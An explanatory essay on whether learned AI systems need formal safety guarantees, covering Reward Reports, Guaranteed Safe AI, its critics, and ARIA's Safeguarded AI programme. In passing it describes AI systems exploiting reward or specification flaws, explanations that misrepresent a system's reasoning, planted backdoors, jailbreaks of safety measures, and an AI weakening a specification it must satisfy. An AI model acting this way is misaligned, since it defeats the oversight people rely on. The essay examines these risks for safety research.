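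Under guidance that the FDA issued in December 2024, a company can submit a plan for updating its product that describes the future changes, how it will test them and what risks they bring. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. For example, the maker of a program that detects irregular heartbeats might plan to retrain it on new data and release the new version only if it misses fewer than one case in 100. If the new version detected all of 300 new cases, the company could be 95% confident that it met that limit. The company would need fresh cases for each version, because a program that developers have repeatedly adjusted to pass the same test may do worse on other patients.

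| Rules | Stated objective | Evidence of performance | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, but words are enough | Yes, against thresholds set in advance | No |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | No | Yes, that the car drives safely and legally | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Some exact rules for behaviour, but no stated reward | Yes, from audits and tests | No |
| US medical-device guidance | Intended use, but not necessarily the reward | Yes, including for planned changes | No |

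### Reward Reports

A company could therefore meet any of these requirements without explaining why it chose its reward or how that reward has changed. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, Sarah Dean, Tom Zick and Nathan Lambert proposed a document called a Reward Report to fill this gap. As described in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, 2022), it covers the system's goals, the reasons for using reinforcement learning or another kind of machine learning, the possible effects on different groups of people, technical details, test results and maintenance plans.

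Designers would keep updating the report after release, because some effects appear only in use. Gilbert's examples include a car that ignores pedestrians because its reward covers only collisions with other cars, and a fleet that blocks other drivers from merging for the sake of safety. Regulators and civil society groups could read the reports, and people affected by a system could comment on them. Gilbert also expects the reports to make it easier to hold designers liable for harm.

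A Reward Report might have helped when OpenAI changed GPT-4o. It would have recorded the new reward based on users' ratings, what the company expected to gain from it and which side effects it planned to look for. A reviewer might then have asked for a flattery test before the release.

A Reward Report takes much less work to write than a formal specification, and it can cover effects that nobody knows how to express in a formula. But a program can't check a policy against the report. A report on the Tartu policies could have described the penalty for running a red light, but a reader would still have had to spot the loophole.

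## Is it acceptable to deploy systems whose rewards carry no formal guarantee?

Some researchers think regulators are too lenient when they accept learned systems for uses that can kill people without requiring a proof. Others think a proof would show little about the real world, or that waiting for one would keep useful systems from people who need them.

### Why some researchers want guarantees

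Even thorough testing can miss serious failures. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. A malicious developer could also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that testers have almost no chance of finding unless they know its trigger. By the rule of three, n trials without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3/n.

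Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About 25% of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures has since cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Engineers calculate the loads, add a safety margin and inspect the result, but they don't prove that the bridge will stand. The comparison is therefore a better argument for explicit models than for proofs.

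The case against relying on tests is also much stronger for rare disasters than for common harms such as the injuries in Waymo's crash record.

Optimisation adds a difficulty that bridge engineers don't face, because training favours whatever behaviour scores highest, including behaviour that exploits flaws in the reward. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says that a proof checker is much harder to exploit than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. A dose program that only stores three expected answers can pass three tests, but nobody can prove that it gives the right dose for every weight.

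The best argument against requiring a formal guarantee is that a system can then exploit flaws in the specification instead. A model trained to write programs that provably meet a specification could pass one badly specified task with any non-negative answer. If the specification is the whole objective of a very capable agent, it may need to contain an impractical amount of information to be safe.

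A third argument is that designers who write the objective first have to decide how much risk is acceptable before anyone is hurt. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally settle that question by public deliberation. If a hospital's doctors had seen the sepsis reward beforehand, they might have objected to how much weight it gave lactate.

However, they could have objected just as well to an objective written in plain English, and more of them would have understood it. Siu and colleagues found that people often misjudge what a formal specification allows. This argument therefore supports publishing the objective, but supports writing it in a formal language only where somebody intends to check a system against it.

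### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal has three parts: a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. For example, a hospital might use a learned controller to charge a large backup battery when electricity is cheap. The specification could be that the battery never gets hotter than 50°C. The world model could be that a minute of charging at full power heats the battery by at most 3°C, and that the battery can warm by at most 1°C more after charging stops. The verifier checks that the controller meets the specification if the world model is right.

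The model gives an upper limit on the temperature, not an exact prediction, and the limit can be true even if the usual rise is only 2°C. Engineers call this a sound overapproximation. It sometimes makes the battery charge more slowly than it safely could.

Dalrymple and colleagues accept a full proof or a proven upper limit on the probability of a violation. They also accept an estimate of that limit if it would converge on a correct value with enough computing time, even though nobody can be sure how far off the estimate is today.

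The verifier doesn't have to analyse the controller's neural network. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence of the approach, describes a design that pairs the learned controller with a simple backup. The learned controller stays in charge only while the backup could still rescue the system:

- At 46°C, another minute at full power could heat the battery to 49°C, and stopping then could let it reach 50°C. The learned controller may continue.
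- At 47°C, the same two steps could end at 51°C, so the backup stops the charging immediately.

Each check looks only two steps ahead, however long the battery is in use. A monitor also compares the readings with the model. If the temperature rises by 4°C in a minute, the model must be wrong, and the backup takes over. This works if the first deviation from the model is small. If a damaged cell heats the battery by 20°C in a minute, the monitor reacts too late.

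### Does a proof only move the problem?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024) that a world model just moves the problem "around a bit", because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that time asking directly what could go wrong.

Andrew Dickson makes a similar point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, using the example of the spacecraft that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that the onboard software was free of certain internal faults, but no guarantee that the craft would land safely or that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the software.

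Defenders reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. In the battery example, the assumptions are two numbers, which engineers can measure far more easily than they can test everything a neural network might do. But the guarantee can't be stronger than those measurements.

The defence is stronger against some other objections. Dickson says advocates expect to prove failure rates of 0% and would need complete data about the initial state of the world. But the advocates' definition allows for probabilities, and the battery's model needs a temperature reading, not the state of every cell. Hatfield-Dodds says even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current tools to verify usefully. But with a backup controller, nobody has to prove anything about the learned model's parameters.

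Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine they are using matches the one described in the proof. Knight Capital's eighth server, which was still running old code, shows that this problem arises in practice. Cryptographic checks can confirm which software a machine is running, but people then have to trust the hardware.

The dispute is sharpest over machines that make DNA. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed requiring such machines to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The defenders suggest making the problem easier by checking only whether any protein that a virus's genes encode could help it enter a human cell. They admit that this check would block some useful gene therapies and that their wider plan for screening DNA is too hard for current methods. The check would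 also miss sequences that do harm in other ways, such as by encoding a toxin.

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, puts the difficulty of defining harm into mathematics. Let O be whether an outcome is really harmful, and S what the specification implies about it. H(O) is the uncertainty about O, measured in bits, and I(O; S) is the part of that uncertainty which the specification removes. Young argues that for an ambiguous concept such as harm,

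I(O; S) < H(O)

Suppose half of all outcomes are harmful, so that H(O) is 1 bit. If the specification correctly determines whether the outcome is harmful in 95% of cases and leaves even odds in the rest, it removes 0.95 bits of uncertainty.

The inequality shows that a gap remains, but the gap could be tiny. The gap also matters less for rules that don't define harm. A 50°C limit on a battery's temperature rules out some harmless temperatures and covers no danger except heat, but anyone with a thermometer can check whether the battery has stayed within it. The defenders make a similar point when they recommend listing the states a system must not enter instead of formalising everything people value.

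They also concede that the approach isn't a promising way to build safe chatbots. They think it suits fields with solid scientific understanding, where outcomes don't depend on what particular individuals do. By that standard, overnight glucose control, stopping distances and position limits are good candidates, while sepsis treatment, giving way to a human driver and market manipulation are poor ones. Hatfield-Dodds favours formal verification as one method among several, but expects machine learning to keep outperforming hand-written software at many tasks. Those learned systems will need some other evidence of safety.

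### Can a fixed specification stay right?

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) argues that any fixed statement of human values will fail as AI systems become more capable and independent. The argument combines three problems from philosophy. First, data about people's choices don't show what they ought to have chosen. Second, values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no set of weights for them is correct. Third, a capable system changes the world its designers wrote the objective for.

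Designers might reward a system for being transparent, by which they mean that it explains its decisions clearly. If the system then learns to give clear explanations that don't reflect how it reached those decisions, "transparent" could mean either clear or accurate. The objective doesn't include this distinction because nobody needed it when the designers wrote the objective.

Spizzirri argues that the known remedies undermine each other. Designers can keep several objectives separate instead of weighting them, but the system must eventually choose one action, which requires hidden weights, an arbitrary choice or a person's judgement. According to Spizzirri, regular retraining doesn't solve the problem either, because the target is still fixed between updates.

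Spizzirri makes the same criticism of reward models trained on people's ratings, so it is no reason to prefer a learned reward to a formal specification. Spizzirri also accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor from outside, and an insulin pump fits that description fairly well. Asking a person is sometimes practical too. A cancer patient usually has time to choose between treatments, whereas a car may have less than a second to brake.

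The argument has more force against general-purpose agents. But Spizzirri's alternative is a system whose values keep developing through interaction with people, and Spizzirri leaves open whether anyone can build one. It would also be very hard to verify, because its specification would keep changing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a more modest remedy. They would approve a system for a limited period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passed verification again. An expiry date would at least make people review the specification.

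### What waiting costs

If a system is already safer than people, each month of delay to complete a proof may lead to avoidable deaths. In *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 report for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared allowing automated cars in the United States once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. In the long run, the earlier release saved more lives in every scenario they modelled, by hundreds of thousands in some.

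Kalra and Groves assumed that, after release, the cars would keep improving and people would use them more and more. An early disaster that turned the public against automated cars could reverse their result. Kalra and Groves also studied the harm done by waiting for better cars, which differs from waiting for a proof about the same cars because the proof may take much less time.

Suppose 40,000 people a year would die on the roads without automated cars, and that these cars could do 5% of the driving with 80% fewer deaths. They would save 40,000 × 0.05 × 0.8 = 1,600 lives a year. Suppose also that proving a safety rule would cut the chance of a faulty update that kills 5,000 people from 10% to 2%. The proof would save 0.08 × 5,000 = 400 lives on average.

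| Delay for the proof | Lives lost by waiting | Lives saved by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | about 270 | 400 |
| 3 months | 400 | 400 |
| 2 years | 3,200 | 400 |

In this example the proof is worth a delay of up to three months. Nobody knows the true chance of such an update, so the table isn't enough to decide whether a real fleet should wait. A company could also start with a few cars and finish the proof before it expands, which would lead to fewer deaths than keeping every car off the road.

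The argument from delay needs good evidence that the new system is better than what people already have. Waymo has such evidence for the roads it uses, but nobody has it for the sepsis policies, so delaying them might cause deaths or prevent them. Delaying a trading system mostly costs its owner money.

### The comparison with medicines

Regulators approve medicines on the evidence of trials, even when nobody knows how they work. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, and researchers still don't fully understand its effect. If trials are enough for a drug, it may seem odd to require a formal guarantee for a program that chooses the dose.

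The comparison holds for trials that measure what matters. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived a heart attack, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. A large randomised trial then found that 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. By counting deaths, the researchers showed that a steady heartbeat was an unreliable proxy for survival.

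People who use this comparison to defend AI systems should therefore want randomised trials for them. Control-IQ, the insulin pump program, has been tested in one. The evidence for the sepsis policies comes from old hospital records, and regulators would be very unlikely to approve a new drug on that kind of evidence alone.

Automated systems also differ from drugs in several ways. A company may retrain a policy every month, while a drug's molecule stays the same after approval. A drug's side effects mostly occur independently in each patient, but a software fault could give patients in every hospital that uses it the wrong dose on the same morning. And a drug's effect on one patient rarely depends on how many others take it, whereas other drivers and traders change their behavior once automated systems are common. The comparison therefore works fairly well for a fixed policy that advises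 doctors, but not for a trading system, because its competitors respond to it.

### Who bears the risk?

Patients in a drug trial consent to its risks, but pedestrians do not consent to the risks of automated cars. A fall in total deaths can hide a change in who dies. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 car occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and automated cars would kill 5 occupants and 45 pedestrians. The total would halve, but pedestrians would be in more danger for the benefit of people in cars. Waymo's record does not show this pattern, since injuries to pedestrians also fell steeply, but a regulator still has to look at each group separately to find out.

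A proof doesn't mean that people have consented to the risk, but a published specification could include a rule that no group's risk may rise. Someone with authority would have to choose that rule. In the UK, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists liability, redress, and the definition of harms and acceptable risks among the gaps in AI regulation.

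Whether failures happen one at a time or all together also matters. Two hypothetical fleets of automated cars each kill ten people a year on average. In the first fleet, the crashes have separate causes, and the yearly total stays fairly close to ten. In the second, every car runs the same software, which causes no deaths except that about once in 100 years a bad update kills 1,000 people. The second fleet has a 90% chance of getting through its first ten years without a death. If it gets one update a year, the millions of journeys in those ten years test only ten updates.

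A staged rollout helps only if the fault becomes apparent quickly, so a formal guarantee is most useful against faults that are present in every copy of the system and cause harm before anyone can intervene.

### What cheap proofs change

The labour that proofs take is now a much weaker argument against requiring them, though until recently it was one of the best. In September 2026, Anthropic released the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. According to the company's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), its AI model Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Mathematicians had been working together on the same task since 2024.

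*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports that by November a team of 1,000 AI agents had reproduced the result with general-purpose tools. In between, Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of agents, directed by Axiom's staff, formalised it in 24 days. They also found 34 noteworthy places where the published record needed correction, including mistakes that experts had missed.

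But both projects began with a statement that mathematicians had already agreed on. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Someone who knows Lean can compare that sentence with its formal version and let the computer check the 13 million lines. "The car must not cause a crash" is about as short, but people have to agree on what counts as causing a crash before any agent can start work.

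The agents also had human proofs to follow. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading the human effort, notes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that the computer-checked version follows a 1995 account of the original argument. A new insulin controller has no such account, and the claim that it is safe may be false. Even then, attempts at a proof that take little effort are useful, because a failed attempt can lead engineers to a case in which the controller breaks the rule.

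For some controllers, the agents could look for a certificate, which is much easier to check than to find. Suppose a controller halves the gap x between a room's temperature and its target every minute. Then x² falls to a quarter of its value every minute, so the temperature must approach the target. Here x² is an obvious certificate. For a complicated system, a neural network can learn a function that plays the same role, and a small, trusted program can then check it.

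Ammann says in *Safeguarded AI* that as proofs become easy to produce, trust depends more and more on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people still have to examine carefully. An AI system can help by producing surprising examples of what a specification allows. It shouldn't make the final decision on a specification that it will later have to satisfy, because it could weaken the specification to make its task easier.

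Cheaper proofs may also change what British safety law expects under the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") rule. When a proof took a team of specialists several years, its cost could easily be grossly disproportionate to the risk. If agents can produce the same proof in two weeks, an employer will find it harder to justify not attempting it.

### Where the UK's Safeguarded AI programme stands

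Dalrymple was the first director of Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) to develop these ideas. ARIA's *Funded projects* gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could run safety-critical systems under mathematical guarantees. Dalrymple hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

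In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand for training specialised models, because general models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the same abilities anyway. Ammann, who has since taken over as director, adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and moved its main applications to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for that work, and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

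There are good reasons to start with software. In an earlier American defence programme, formally verified components withstood sustained attack by expert testers, even in a helicopter with people on board. But Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds would expect proofs to work best on software, because a program is already a set of exact symbols. Success there wouldn't show that anyone can model a hospital ward or a busy junction well enough. The first round of projects on physical systems, including one on the supply of medicines, will run to its planned end and may provide some evidence.

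ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress, not to any failure of the method, so the change isn't evidence that the critics were right. But it means the programme will do less to refute them than originally planned.

### Formal limits on a few severe harms

A middle position is to prove that a system respects a few limits and let it learn everything else from a reward. The limits should cover severe harms that are almost never justified, that sensors can detect in time, and that engineers understand well enough to model. The table applies this approach to some of the systems discussed above.

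| System | Formal limit | Left to learning | Evidence needed for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | Safe following distance | When to merge, overtake or give way | Crash rates against human drivers |
| Insulin pump | No background insulin when glucose is about to fall too low | Doses at other times | Randomised trial |
| Sepsis adviser | No drug to which the patient has a recorded severe allergy | Doses of fluids and vasopressors | Randomised trial |
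| Trading system | Cap on shares held plus open buy orders | When and how much to trade | Checks for manipulation and collusion |

Young proposes physical limits on a robot's speed, force and reach that, like a circuit breaker, work regardless of what the software does. If its motors were too weak to exceed a safe force, a real care robot couldn't press on a patient as hard as the simulated one did, whatever its reward.

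This arrangement leaves gaps. The insulin rule in the table, for example, doesn't protect a patient from too little insulin. A company might also advertise the proof and neglect the evidence in the last column, which in most of these cases is harder to obtain and covers far more of what the system does.

Learning can also push a system to its limit. If the hospital's battery controller is rewarded for using cheap electricity and not penalized for heat, it will learn to charge hard until the backup stops it. The battery will then be near 47°C much of the time, where a small error in the model matters most. Engineers can reduce the danger by penalizing time spent near the limit and counting how often the backup takes over. If the count rises after retraining, the new policy relies on the backup more than the old one did, and the engineers can investigate before the battery overheats.
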